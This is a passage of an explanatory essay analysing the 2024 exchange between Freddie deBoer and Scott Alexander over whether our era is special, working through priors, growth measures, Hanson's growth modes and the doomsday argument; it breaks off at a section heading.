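# Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander on temporal Copernicanism and whether our era is special

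## DeBoer's argument that we should not expect to live in special times

Under the temporal Copernican principle, we assume that we do not live in a particularly important period of human history unless someone shows us strong evidence that we do. The American essayist Freddie deBoer proposed the principle in September 2024, mainly to argue against people who expect artificial intelligence to remake human life within decades. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and whom deBoer had listed among the people who violate the principle, answered that deBoer had counted the wrong thing, and deBoer replied. They disagree about a general problem in probability, namely how much people can infer about their own era just from the fact that history is long and a life is short.

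DeBoer is a writer and academic with a Substack newsletter and a first book, *The Cult of Smart* (2020), according to his Daily Beast author page, *Freddie deBoer*. *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, Daniel Immerwahr's (2024) book review in The Atlantic, prompted his essay. Harari is the Israeli historian whose *Sapiens* (2011) has sold more than 25 million copies. His new book, *Nexus*, follows information technologies from storytelling to mass media and beyond. Immerwahr thought it Harari's grimmest work yet, according to The Week's summary of the review. He found the warning about AI alarming and asked whether it helps anyone avoid the danger. DeBoer was much harsher, writing that Harari keeps telling readers they stand on the brink of humanity-altering change, in terms too vague for anyone to prove him wrong.

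DeBoer published his essay in the days before 10 September 2024, when Immerwahr's review was already in circulation. Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, went out by email on 10 September, and Clark (2024), in *Fwd*, passed a dated copy to a discussion group two days later. DeBoer soon answered Alexander in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. The exchange took place in 2024, not 2025 as some people say, although deBoer did return to the theme in the summer of 2025.

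### From place to date

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that we do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. It is named after Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the center. Holz explains in *Casting aside Copernicus* that, under this principle, a random observer at this moment would see the same universe we see, with galaxies distributed smoothly on large scales.

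In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer writes that people put the Earth at the center partly for religious reasons and partly because each of us experiences the whole world through our own consciousness, which leads us to think we must be special. The habit that misled us about our place in the universe may also mislead us about our place in time. DeBoer knows that cosmologists already apply their principle to time, but he sets that version aside because he wants a rule for the human timeline.

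Typicality is harder to establish for dates than for places. An astronomer who calls the Sun a typical star can name the relevant set, the main-sequence stars of our galaxy, and check the Sun against it. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) gives this same example and notes that typicality in time has no such grounding. DeBoer has to choose the set himself. He picks 300,000 years of human existence, some of them still in the future, and treats any stretch of them as interchangeable with any other. Holz also specifies that observers everywhere see the same universe "at this moment". This version of the cosmological principle is about space, and a universe that is uniform across space can still look very different from one epoch to the next.

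### The share of history that one life covers

DeBoer estimates that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. He adds another 50,000 years for the future, which he regards as conservative, for a total of 300,000. Harari, with luck, will live to 100. DeBoer puts that lifespan at ".33%" of the total and asks whether it isn't a very bad assumption that this period is special.

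The printed figure is wrong by a factor of ten. One hundred years out of 300,000 is 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%, as Alexander noted in passing before turning to what he considered the real mistake. The correction helps deBoer, because his case gets stronger as the share gets smaller. A longer future would also help his case. DeBoer allows that humanity might last 500,000 years in all, or a million, which would reduce the share to 0.02% or 0.01%.

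To turn a share of history into a probability, deBoer must assume that the important event is equally likely to fall in any calendar year. Alexander disputes this assumption in his reply, and deBoer himself mentions that about 7% of all the humans who have ever existed are alive now, a share some 200 times larger than the one he gets from years.

Even if years are the right thing to count, deBoer gives one number for two probabilities that can differ greatly. He first asks about the odds that Harari's lifespan overlaps with *the most important* period in human history, and in the next sentence about the odds that it overlaps with *a* particularly important period.

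The 1-in-3,000 figure applies to an event that happens at a single moment. A life is more likely to overlap with a period, because a period has length. A 100-year life overlaps with a period of L years if the period begins at any time from L years before the birth up to the death, a window of 100 + L years. The chance is therefore roughly (100 + L)/300,000, ignoring small corrections at the two ends of history. If history contains several such periods, far enough apart that no life could overlap with two of them, the chance of living during one is the sum of their individual chances.

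| Length of the period | Chance of overlap, one such period | Chance of overlap, ten such periods |
|---|---|---|
| A single moment | 0.033% | 0.33% |
| 140 years | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 years | 0.37% | 3.7% |
| 5,000 years | 1.7% | 17% |

DeBoer's misprinted 0.33% would be right for one period of 900 years. The bottom right corner of the table assumes ten periods of 5,000 years, which is a stretch, because they would fill a sixth of human existence and "particularly important" would no longer mean much. But if history has had ten great turning points, each lasting a thousand years, the chance of living through part of one is nearly 4%, more than a hundred times deBoer's corrected figure.

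DeBoer mainly targets predictions of "civilization-altering, reality-overhauling change" and is more lenient toward claims about politics or ordinary technology. Alexander calls such a change the singularity and borrows a definition from Robin Hanson, who is also on deBoer's list. Hanson defines it as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, the only two so far. Alexander notes that both were long processes. If, for illustration, the Agricultural Revolution took 5,000 years and the Industrial Revolution 200, a 100-year life placed at random in the 300,000 years has a chance of (5,100 + 300)/300,000, or 1.8%, of overlapping one of them. Almost all of that chance comes from the Agricultural Revolution. For a sudden change, the chance falls back toward 1 in 3,000, and Alexander expects a singularity to be quicker than either revolution. By deBoer's own measure,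 then, a fast transformation in any given lifetime remains unlikely. But his calculation cannot support the broader rule about important periods of every kind, at least until he says how many there are and how long they last.

### A slowdown since 1970, and the need for extraordinary evidence

DeBoer anticipates the obvious objection that we need not guess at random whether our time is special, because we can see that it is. Charts of economic or technological growth run flat for 10,000 years and then shoot upward. He argues that the scale of such charts hides a steep decline in growth that began around fifty years ago. He considers the gains of roughly 1830 to 1970, including electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, immensely more consequential in human terms than the iPhone. He and Alexander later argued about the evidence for that slowdown.

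DeBoer's claim that the years from 1830 to 1970 were extraordinary is in tension with the principle it is meant to defend. If he is right about those years, everyone who lived in them and applied his rule would have wrongly concluded that their era was not special. This doesn't refute the rule, because a good default can have exceptions and a 140-year period would include only about 1 in 1,250 randomly placed lives. But people living in an exceptional period would need some way to recognize it.

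DeBoer writes that "of course" we could occupy a special time, but that saying so is an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence and an extraordinary effort to overcome our natural bias toward the present. So his rule is best read as one about the prior probability, or prior, which is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it.

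That prior determines how much evidence would count as extraordinary. The calculation is usually done by converting the prior into odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 1 in 3,000 means odds of 1 to 2,999, so a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 would raise the claim's probability to 50%, and a ratio of about 27,000 would raise it to 90%. With the 3.7% prior in the table, the ratios needed are only 26 and about 240. The burden of proof deBoer places on his opponents therefore changes more than a hundredfold depending on which question he is asking.

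Everyday observation often supplies ratios in the thousands, enough to overcome a low prior. Alexander gives the example of being born in Los Angeles, for which he puts the prior at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. That is close to deBoer's figure for living at the decisive moment. But anyone who saw the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward window should immediately become nearly certain of having been born in Los Angeles. DeBoer and Alexander disagree about what would count as similarly clear evidence that our era is special.

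DeBoer ends his essay by predicting that in 25, 50 or 500 years, people will almost certainly not look back on the 2020s or the first half of this century as a key inflection point. This goes further than a starting assumption that our era is not special, because it also requires him to judge that the evidence that AI will make it special is weak. The essay offers little argument for that judgment beyond some scorn for what current systems produce.

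### What a bias can and cannot show

The rest of deBoer's case is about the people who make the predictions. He asks Harari, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Alexander and the others on his list how much of their view of the future comes from a need to believe that their times matter because they do. In his reply to Alexander, deBoer repeats the charge more gently, saying that we overrate our own time because each of us lives as a consciousness, and not through any fault of intellect or character.

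DeBoer developed the idea most fully a year later in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, written in the summer of 2025, no later than the week of 4 August, when a contributor to a discussion site answered him. Near the end of a long post on embryo selection, Alexander had wondered whether people would still be growing old and developing type II diabetes in 2070. DeBoer admired the post but was dismayed by the remark, which he saw as a sudden drop from rigor into fantasy. He now attributed the excitement about AI to "twin pillars": a deep dissatisfaction with modern life, and the natural human habit of ranking one's own time above all others simply because it is one's own. He added that he has to remind himself of this too.

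DeBoer places AI enthusiasts in a long line of millenarian movements, whose members expect a great break that will sweep away the existing order. He cites the Xhosa girl who persuaded her community that slaughtering its cattle would bring rebirth and drive off the British, which led to famine; the Pai Mārire movement among the Maori; and the Jacobins, who expected a republic of virtue and reason once they had smashed the old regime. His secular example is the Human Genome Project. He recalls that very clever people were convinced it would transform medicine and the economy, and that some futurists hoped it would end death, but that the consequences were underwhelming.

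The contributor who answered deBoer in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025) shared much of his skepticism and expected human-level AI much later than the enthusiasts do, but objected to his psychological explanation of their beliefs. C.S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how the opponent came to be so silly. If someone tells you their bank balance, you can't find out whether the figure is right from a theory about their embarrassment over money; you have to check the account. The contributor granted that deBoer does check the enthusiasts' claims, by pointing to failed predictions and the shortcomings of current systems. But even if fear of boredom and death drove every AI enthusiast, their predictions might still come true.

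This is hard to dispute logically, and a numerical example makes it more exact. Suppose that 90% of people in a pivotal age believe their age is pivotal, and that because of bias 60% of people in ordinary ages believe the same. The likelihood ratio of the belief is then 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 3,000 to only about 1 in 2,000. If the bias is so strong that 90% believe it in every age, the ratio is 1 and the belief is worthless as evidence. The probability would fall below the prior only if the belief were more common in ordinary ages than in pivotal ones, and deBoer gives no reason to think it is. Bias is therefore a good reason to ignore the enthusiasts' confidence, but not a reason to think them less likely to be right than if they had said nothing.

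DeBoer still has a decent case for a lower starting probability. Hardly anyone calculates a prior. People begin with a feeling about how likely something is, and if that feeling is reliably too high, they should lower it, just as they would subtract two pounds from the reading of a bathroom scale that runs two pounds heavy. This correction is not a fallacy, because the bias affects the starting point itself. However, deBoer does not say how large the correction should be, and it applies only to the feeling. Someone who begins with a calculated figure, such as deBoer's 1 in 3,000, has nothing to correct, and lowering the figure further would count the same doubt twice.

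The other part is the track record, which is evidence about whether such predictions are true, whatever the motives behind them. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, the chance of a success after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). After a hundred failed prophecies of a great break, the next one would have about a 1% chance of coming true. The result depends on which predictions are counted. DeBoer's list consists of failures, most of them religious or political. By his own account of the century after 1870, a prediction made that year that new inventions would transform daily life within a century would have been right, and a fair tally of predictions about technology has to include such successes.

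In the reply where he restated the bias toward seeing one's own time as special, deBoer also argued that people naturally adapt until the extraordinary seems mundane, so that remarkable technologies become boring at a relentless pace. People who adapt that quickly might well fail to notice that they are living through a major change. DeBoer does not say which tendency is stronger, so it is uncertain how much we should correct our judgment of our own era, and perhaps even in which direction.

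In the 2025 essay, deBoer also proposes a test that does not depend on anyone's motives: "Show me." Within a quarter-century of becoming a mass consumer product, he writes, the car had utterly changed the American landscape, and anyone on a hill above a town at night could see what electrification had done. He will be impressed by AI when its promoters can point to changes on that scale instead of promising them. He concedes that large language models are at an early stage and may yet change the world. ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote, while he allows the car twenty-five years. His test is a fair way to decide whether a revolution has happened, but it can settle forecasts like Harari's and Alexander's only after the fact.

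## Alexander's reply that the answer depends on what is counted

Alexander objected to spreading probability evenly over calendar years, as deBoer did, because the events in dispute come from technology, which has not developed at a steady pace. He applied deBoer's rule to two recent dangers, proposed counting things other than years, and estimated a prior of about 30% for a singularity within one lifetime.

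### Two dangers in one lifetime

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Alexander thinks this was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself in 300,000 years. It happened 41 years before he wrote, within deBoer's lifetime. The present warming, which Alexander considers the biggest climate shock of that period, has also happened within deBoer's lifetime. If such events were spread evenly over the 300,000 years, each would be very unlikely to fall within one lifetime.

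He calls them "three-in-a-thousand coincidences", which repeats the tenfold error he had just corrected. The slip weakens his argument, because two independent coincidences of the correct size have a joint probability of 1 in 9 million, a hundred times smaller than his wording implies.

However, Alexander picked both events knowing when they had happened. Anyone who searches through plagues, eruptions, famines and wars for a record set in recent decades will sometimes find one by luck. Luck is a smaller problem than loose definitions, because if each kind of disaster had a 1 in 3,000 chance of setting its record during a given life, Alexander would have to search about 2,000 kinds for a 50% chance of finding one.

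In the email version of his post, Alexander wrote that the Petrov incident was the closest humanity had come to "annihilation". Russell Standish replied to that version in a discussion group, objecting that the eruption of Mount Toba about 70,000 years ago had nearly driven humans extinct and left a genetic bottleneck. In a footnote, Alexander calls Toba overrated. The web version of the post says "self-annihilation", which excludes volcanoes but also makes the claim nearly true by definition, because nobody could have destroyed the species before nuclear weapons existed. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten doubted that even a full nuclear war in 1983 would have killed everyone. Alexander also allows that the Cuban Missile Crisis may have been worse. He thinks it proves his point just as well, although it happened about 60 years ago, before deBoer was born.

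The climate example is weaker. In a footnote, Alexander admits that the warming at the start of the Eemian, 130,000 years ago, was larger, but says it took several thousand years. In the web version, he adds that he may be "cheating" by not defining a climate shock rigorously, and claims only that ours is at least the biggest of the past few millennia. If that means 5,000 years, a 100-year life would include the biggest shock by chance one time in fifty, which is no great coincidence. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended the original claim by comparing speeds. Temperatures have risen about 0.015 degrees a year since 1974, while even a generous reading of the steepest earlier warming, 10 degrees in 2,000 years, gives 0.005. Another commenter replied that tree rings and similar records smooth out short swings, so a brief ancient shock might not show up in them.

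Alexander's better argument, which needs no examples, is that new weapons and environmental disasters were obviously more likely to appear in the 20th century than in the century after 184,500 BC. This is enough to rule out measuring the risk of man-made dangers by calendar years, but it doesn't establish what to count instead.

### Years, lives and advances

Alexander sorts events by their measure, the quantity over which they are evenly spread. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so he fully accepts deBoer's method for them and puts the chance that the biggest strike in human history falls within a given life at 0.03%. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, makes a similar argument from the length of the past. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, he points out that humans have lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural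 pandemics for 2,000 centuries. If those had carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion, so natural risks must be low. The argument doesn't show that the risk from nuclear weapons is low, because they have existed for less than one century.

The chance of other events depends on how many people are alive. If every human has the same chance of becoming the greatest playwright in history, then the chance that this playwright is alive today is 7%, which is deBoer's own figure for the share of all humans who are alive now. Alexander wonders why deBoer still led with a much smaller figure. He adds in a footnote that because a life lasts many years, about 10% of all humans will have been alive at some point during yours by the time you die.

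Even here someone has to decide which people to count. The playwright example comes from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Rushton, in *Population and artistic genius*, quotes his case against Shakespeare: about half the people born since 1600 were born in the last hundred years, and perhaps ten million people could read when Shakespeare wrote, compared with more than a billion in the West today. Counting only literate people gives the present a much larger share of the total.

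Alexander puts nuclear weapons, global warming and the singularity in a third group of events, whose probability he spreads evenly over techno-economic advance. A century with a hundred times as much progress as another should then have a hundred times the chance of containing the decisive invention. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that inventions are not random draws, because nobody could have built a transistor before the discovery of electricity. The answer in the thread was that the probabilities describe our uncertainty, and that you have to know how a transistor works before you can rule out an early one. This seems right, but an even spread becomes less useful as someone learns more about how one invention leads to another.

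Alexander says his scheme is loosely based on an argument of Ord's, without naming the work. Ord had made a similar argument in a comment on MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), where he proposed measuring time "with a clock that ticks as each lifetime ends" rather than each second. Since about a twentieth of all people ever born are alive now, the coming century then counts as roughly 1/20 of human history instead of 1/2,000. Another commenter calculated that the share is between 1/14 and 1/7 if you count years lived instead of births, presumably because so many people in the past died young. MacAskill agreed that the case for counting people was strong. But Ord's comment includes nothing like Alexander's third group, on which his 30% depends entirely.

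### How much growth one lifetime contains

Alexander first tries world GDP as a measure of advance. In real terms, it was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now. About 66% of all economic growth in history, $80 trillion of the $120 trillion, has therefore happened in deBoer's lifetime.

He rejects this measure because it makes recent improvements look too large. Suppose the Agricultural Revolution raised a field's yield from 10 bushels of corn to 100, and a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but nobody would call it the more important invention. Alexander therefore prefers log growth, in which every doubling counts the same, whatever the starting size. On a log scale, the tenfold gain from farming is about 230 times as large as the tractor's 1% gain. He estimates that about 20% of log growth has happened in deBoer's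 lifetime.

That percentage depends on where history begins. Alexander does not say where he began, but working backward gives an estimate. A tripling is ln 3, or 1.10, in natural logarithms. If that is 20% of total growth, the total is 5.5, so output has grown about 240-fold from roughly $0.5 trillion. That is approximately the output of the world in 1500, with half a billion people living on $1,000 a year each. His 20% therefore leaves out nearly all of human existence, including the Agricultural Revolution.

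The table extends the calculation to earlier starting points. It uses round population figures and the same $1,000 a year per person, which is close to bare subsistence.

| Start of the count | Population | World output | Share of log growth in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 500 million | $500 billion | 20% |
| Year 1 | 200 million | $200 billion | 17% |
| 10,000 BCE | 5 million | $5 billion | 11% |
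| 300,000 BCE | 1 million | $1 billion | 9% |

So the share falls by about half when the count covers the whole species. The inputs are guesses, and published estimates for the distant past are not much more reliable. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* recounts that the economist Michael Kremer took population figures back a million years in 1993. Robin Hanson was then the first to study economic output over such a long period, relying mainly on numbers from Brad DeLong. DeLong had combined modern output statistics with older population estimates, so his figures for prehistoric output largely reflect population. Because the shares are calculated from logarithms, even large errors in the inputs change them only modestly. If the output for 300,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the last share in the table still lies between 8% and 12%.

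The choice of starting date matters more. MacAskill had raised the same difficulty with Ord, asking whether to count from the information age, the Industrial Revolution, the first humans or the first mammals. Someone in that discussion replied that the date makes little difference when you count people, because so few lived in the early periods. It makes a large difference when you count log growth, because a doubling from one million people to two million counts as much as a doubling of the modern economy. World output in the table doubles about nine times between 300,000 BCE and 1500, but only about 1.6 times in deBoer's lifetime.

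Using output per person avoids some of this trouble. World population rose from about 4.5 billion to 8.1 billion over deBoer's lifetime, so output per person grew by only two-thirds while total output tripled. If output per person began at $1,000 and is now nearly $15,000, deBoer's lifetime contains about 19% of its log growth. That share is about the same whether the count starts in 1500 or 300,000 BCE, because output per person stayed near subsistence for most of history. It is also close to Alexander's 20%, and is perhaps the best defense of his figure. However, this measure almost entirely leaves out the Agricultural Revolution, which fed many more people without making the average person much richer.

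DeBoer had argued that progress slowed after about 1970, so Alexander repeated the exercise with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. Economists who believe in a slowdown usually cite this measure. Alexander estimated that about 35% of all the increase in TFP, and 15% of the log increase, still fell within deBoer's lifetime. He got both figures by "eyeballing" a paper that he links to but does not name.

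These two readings are consistent with each other only if TFP rose about fourteenfold over the whole period his source covered. At 1% to 2% growth a year, that takes between 130 and 260 years. The figures are too rough to fix a starting date, but they suggest that the series covers only the industrial era. Economists need records of hours worked and capital employed to calculate TFP, and no such records exist for the first farmers.

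### Fire, farming and fertilizer

Growth statistics can also leave out what made an advance important. *Summary of history empowerment and well being lens*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites one estimate that the increase in lifespans over roughly the past century was worth about as much as all measured growth in world output in that time. Several of the advances on deBoer's list, such as sanitation and germ theory, did much of their good by lengthening lives. A measure that included health would give more weight to the decades he considers exceptional, although lifespans have kept rising during his lifetime too.

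Alexander's readers tried to rank inventions directly but disagreed about what made one important. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten ranked the control of fire first, then language, then agriculture, because the foundation is the most important part of a building. This commenter considered the Haber-Bosch process, which makes nitrogen fertilizer from the air, only an elaboration of the original discovery of fertilizer. Another replied that without synthetic fertilizer the Earth could feed at most about 4 billion people, and probably only 2 or 3 billion, whereas with it the limit is at least 10 billion. More people also make more discoveries. By the same reasoning, the printing press was more than a minor addition to writing, because it spread reading from a small minority to whole societies.

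A reader also pointed out that Haber-Bosch had rivals. Norway fixed nitrogen with electric arcs, which was profitable only where hydroelectric power was cheap. If Haber and Bosch had failed, someone might have fixed nitrogen well enough by another method, in which case their invention would deserve less credit than nitrogen fixation in general.

These standards favor different eras. If an invention is important because later ones depend on it, the earliest inventions will nearly always win, and people alive today have very little chance of witnessing the most important one. If importance means the change an invention makes to human numbers or incomes, the industrial period ranks much higher. Log growth falls between these standards and assumes that every doubling is equally likely to contain the greatest advance. Alexander gives a good reason to prefer it to absolute growth, but the corn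 example does not show that a doubling in 1990 mattered as much as one in 8000 BCE. There are also possible measures other than GDP. For weapons that could end civilization, one commenter suggested counting the total energy humans can control.

### From 15% to 30%

Alexander settles on 15% as the chance that the most exciting technological advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He called this "a conservative number" in the email and "my best guess" in the web version. His estimate covers only advances to date, while deBoer had asked about all of human history, including the future. If the world economy eventually grows another thousandfold, the 11% in the table for a count starting in 10,000 BCE falls to about 6.5%.

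But a forecast of the singularity needs only a rate at which very large changes arrive, and doesn't have to show that the singularity will be bigger than every other future event. Alexander uses Hanson's definition of such a change, one on the scale of farming or industry. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. In a message to a mailing list that June, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the current doubling time at 15 years and suggested that the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year.

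Hanson's definition makes the singularity something statisticians could recognize. Standish thought that an information revolution equal to the other two had been running since about 1994, and some of Alexander's commenters agreed. That revolution doesn't qualify under Hanson's definition, because world output tripled over deBoer's lifetime, doubling only every 25 to 30 years.

Alexander reasons that a change of this size has happened twice, and that each had a 15% chance of falling within a lifetime like deBoer's, so the chance of seeing one is about 30%. But 0.3 is the expected number of such changes in a lifetime. The chance of at least one is a little lower, because the sum counts the case of two changes in one lifetime twice. If the changes arrive at random, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. As a check, Alexander notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.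 But the two changes were closer to a hundred lifetimes apart, so three or four lifetimes is a short wait by comparison.

Multiplying by two has a more serious fault. The 15% comes from productivity figures that apparently cover only the industrial era, which contains just one of the two revolutions. To count both, we should use the share of growth since before farming began, which is about 9% to 11%. Two revolutions then give an expected 0.19 to 0.22 changes, or a 17% to 20% chance of at least one. If we keep the 15% and count only the Industrial Revolution, the chance is 14%, or 17% using the 19% share for output per person. These chances are all lower than Alexander's estimate but still more than 400 times deBoer's 1 in 3,000.

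A rate based on two cases is also very uncertain. Even if the changes arrive at random, a count of two gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the true average over the same amount of growth. With Alexander's 15%, the chance could be anywhere from 4% to 66%.

The two cases were also chosen for their size, so their number depends on where someone draws the line. A commenter proposed fire, the domestication of animals and writing as changes of similar consequence. With five changes instead of two, the 26% would become 53%. A reply in the thread excluded fire because it is older than human history and treated domestication as part of agriculture, which leaves writing. There may also be no separate events to count. According to Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, the rapid growth of the past 200 years could reflect either a new growth mode or one continuous acceleration.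 Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* concludes more cautiously from the same history that, because growth has sped up before, someone who doesn't trust any detailed explanation should give some probability to its speeding up again. That argument doesn't depend on there being exactly two past changes, but it doesn't produce the 30% figure.

Finally, the 15% is the share of growth between deBoer's birth and 2024, and on Hanson's definition no new revolution happened in those years. Alexander concedes in a footnote that he has blurred "lifespan" with "lifespan so far", and thinks the difference is no more than a factor of two or three. A forecast has to use future growth. If deBoer lives another forty years and the world economy triples again, the chance of a change on Hanson's scale is still 17% to 20%, or about 15% if growth averages 2% a year.

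Those figures cover a revolution from any cause. As one commenter observed, a few decades ago most people would have bet on nuclear energy as the next great change, and the more candidates there are, the smaller AI's share of the probability.

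## What one's place in history can show

Alexander could estimate how often great economic changes arrive because two have already happened. Human extinction has never happened, so he needed another way to judge the chance that it comes within our lifetimes. DeBoer had suggested it would be crazy if the apocalypse came tomorrow and you, of all the humans who have ever existed, had been right to expect it. Alexander answered that about 7% of all humans would be in that position, roughly the chance of being born in North America.

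The 7% figure measures how surprised we should be to find ourselves in the last generation if the world does end now. Alexander saw that it doesn't settle how likely the apocalypse is, because the end could be millions of years and trillions of people away. He suspected that the doomsday argument, which holds that our position in the order of human births makes a very long human future less likely, could supply that probability. He wasn't sure how to do the calculation and guessed "maybe 7%".

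### An older temporal Copernican principle

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from one's existence as a particular observer at a particular place and time. Alexander accused deBoer of reinventing it and making beginner's mistakes. The idea was not new. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule in *Nature* for predicting how long things will last. A critique from 2000, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, describes the justification offered for the rule as a "temporal version of the Copernican principle", which holds that when you come across something in progress, you have not arrived at a special time.

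Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. If his visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half. In that case, the Wall would last between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or another 2.7 to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

Gott treats the observer's position in human history as random and uses it to estimate how long that history will be in total. DeBoer assumes a total of 300,000 years and asks how likely a given life is to overlap with something important. His assumption fits badly with the idea that we are typical. At roughly today's 130 million births a year, the 50,000 future years he assumes, which he calls conservative, would add 6.5 trillion people to the 117 billion born so far. Everyone alive now would be among the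 first 2% of humans. DeBoer can avoid this by counting years, since 250,000 of his 300,000 have passed, but then he needs a reason to count years instead of people.

### The chance that the world ends in our lifetime

Your birth rank, or your place in the order of all human births, is about 117 billion. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total that humanity eventually reaches, the chance that the total stays below n billion is 1 − 117/n, because your rank would have to be more than 117/n of the way through. Fifty more years at 130 million births a year would add 6.5 billion people, for a total of 123.5 billion. Under this assumption, the chance that humanity ends before reaching that total is 1 − 117/123.5, or 5.3%.

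The inputs are sound enough. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organization, starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and applies assumed birth rates to each period since. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives 117.02 billion births by 2022, and 6.8% of those people were alive then. Its projections imply 135 to 138 million births a year up to 2050, which would raise the answer to about 5.5%. The estimate for the past is much rougher, since no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human timeline. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gets 93 billion from an older data set that begins 50,000 years ago, and more than 140 billion from the same data using a simpler method devised by school pupils. Those totals give 6.5% and 4.4%.

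Alexander's guess of 7% was close, and not entirely by luck. About 8 billion people are alive now, and at current rates another 8 billion will be born in the next 60 years. If "our lifetime" means those 60 years, the formula gives 6.3%.

However, the formula gives a probability of extinction without using any facts about nuclear weapons, pandemics or other possible causes. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* explains that this is possible because Gott's argument supplies its own prior, leaving no room for yours. That prior treats every doubling as equally likely, so a total between 200 and 400 billion has the same probability as one between 400 and 800 billion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the exclusion of your own prior a crucial flaw. For example, someone who knows that terrorists have parked a truck full of explosives near Stonehenge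 should not forecast its future from its age.

Bostrom prefers the version by the philosopher John Leslie, who in 1989 was the first to set out the argument clearly in print. Leslie starts from whatever prior you hold and shifts it. In Bostrom's example, you think there is a 5% chance that humanity will total 200 billion people and a 95% chance that it will total 200 trillion. Bostrom puts your birth rank at 60 billion, which is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, because there are then a thousand times fewer ranks you could have had. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 1,000 raises the 5% to about 98%.

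In Leslie's version, the answer to Alexander's question depends on how many people you expect ever to live if we avoid extinction soon. Suppose that, for ordinary reasons, you give extinction in the next fifty years a 1% chance, and otherwise expect a total of one trillion people. Taking your birth rank into account raises the 1% to about 8%. If you expect ten trillion people instead, the chance rises to 46%. This may be why Alexander says in a footnote that he sometimes got figures higher than 7% when he tried the calculation.

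The argument also counts against some futures that Alexander says anthropic reasoning does not affect. Gott put the chance of our colonizing the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonization would probably mean at least a billion times as many people in the future as in the past. The argument would not count in this way against a technological revolution that left the population roughly unchanged.

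### Births, birthdays and reference classes

Alexander defended the reasoning using his own time of birth, 11:30 in the morning on 7 November 1984. If he knew only that he was born 11.5 hours into a day, he would guess that he was born halfway through it and that a day lasts 23 hours. By the same method, he would guess that a month lasts 14 days and a year 622 days. The guesses are crude, but none is badly wrong, as the theory predicts. Doubling the elapsed time gives less than a tenth of the true length only for someone born in the first twentieth of the interval.

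One reader tried the method on a randomly chosen word, "inflation", which has no connection with the calendar. Doubling its nine letters gives a month of 18 days, which is closer to the truth than Alexander's guess. Getting within a factor of two or three is evidently too easy to prove much.

Another reader pointed out that Alexander's example counts time, whereas the doomsday argument counts births. The two measures give incompatible forecasts for human history, and Alexander had admitted that he was conflating them. The table assumes 250,000 years of past history, 117 billion past births and 130 million births a year from now on.

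| Humanity ends within | Chance, counting births | Chance, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.3% | 0.02% |
| 100 years | 10% | 0.04% |
| 900 years | 50% | 0.4% |
| 17,000 years | 95% | 6% |

Births are the better unit to count if the rule is meant to be right for most of the people who use it. If everyone who ever lives bets against being in the first 5% of births, 95% of them will win, whatever the total turns out to be. Counting years gives no such guarantee, because people are concentrated in the latest years. But the people who lose the bet on births all live early and have no way of knowing it. By PRB's figures, about 9 billion people had been born by 8000 BCE. A farmer born then would have calculated a 92% chance that humanity would die out before reaching 117 billion births, a total it has already reached. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies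 to a similar case about a Cro-Magnon that a good method can still mislead a few unlucky users.

Anyone who counts births must decide whose births to count. Philosophers call the group from which you treat yourself as a random draw your reference class. It might contain all *Homo sapiens*, every member of the genus *Homo*, or only people who have heard of the doomsday argument. Alexander told his readers that any class you belong to will do, because each answers a different question. Even the class of Californians will do, if the question is when there will be no more Californians. But different classes often give different estimates for the same event. Including earlier human species raises the number of past births and so lowers the estimated chance of extinction in the next fifty years, though the danger itself hasn't changed.

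Lacki (2021) argues in *The Noonday Argument* that this kind of reasoning leads to solipsism. It penalizes a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers in it, so it most favors the theory in which you are the only observer.

### Self-indication and its price

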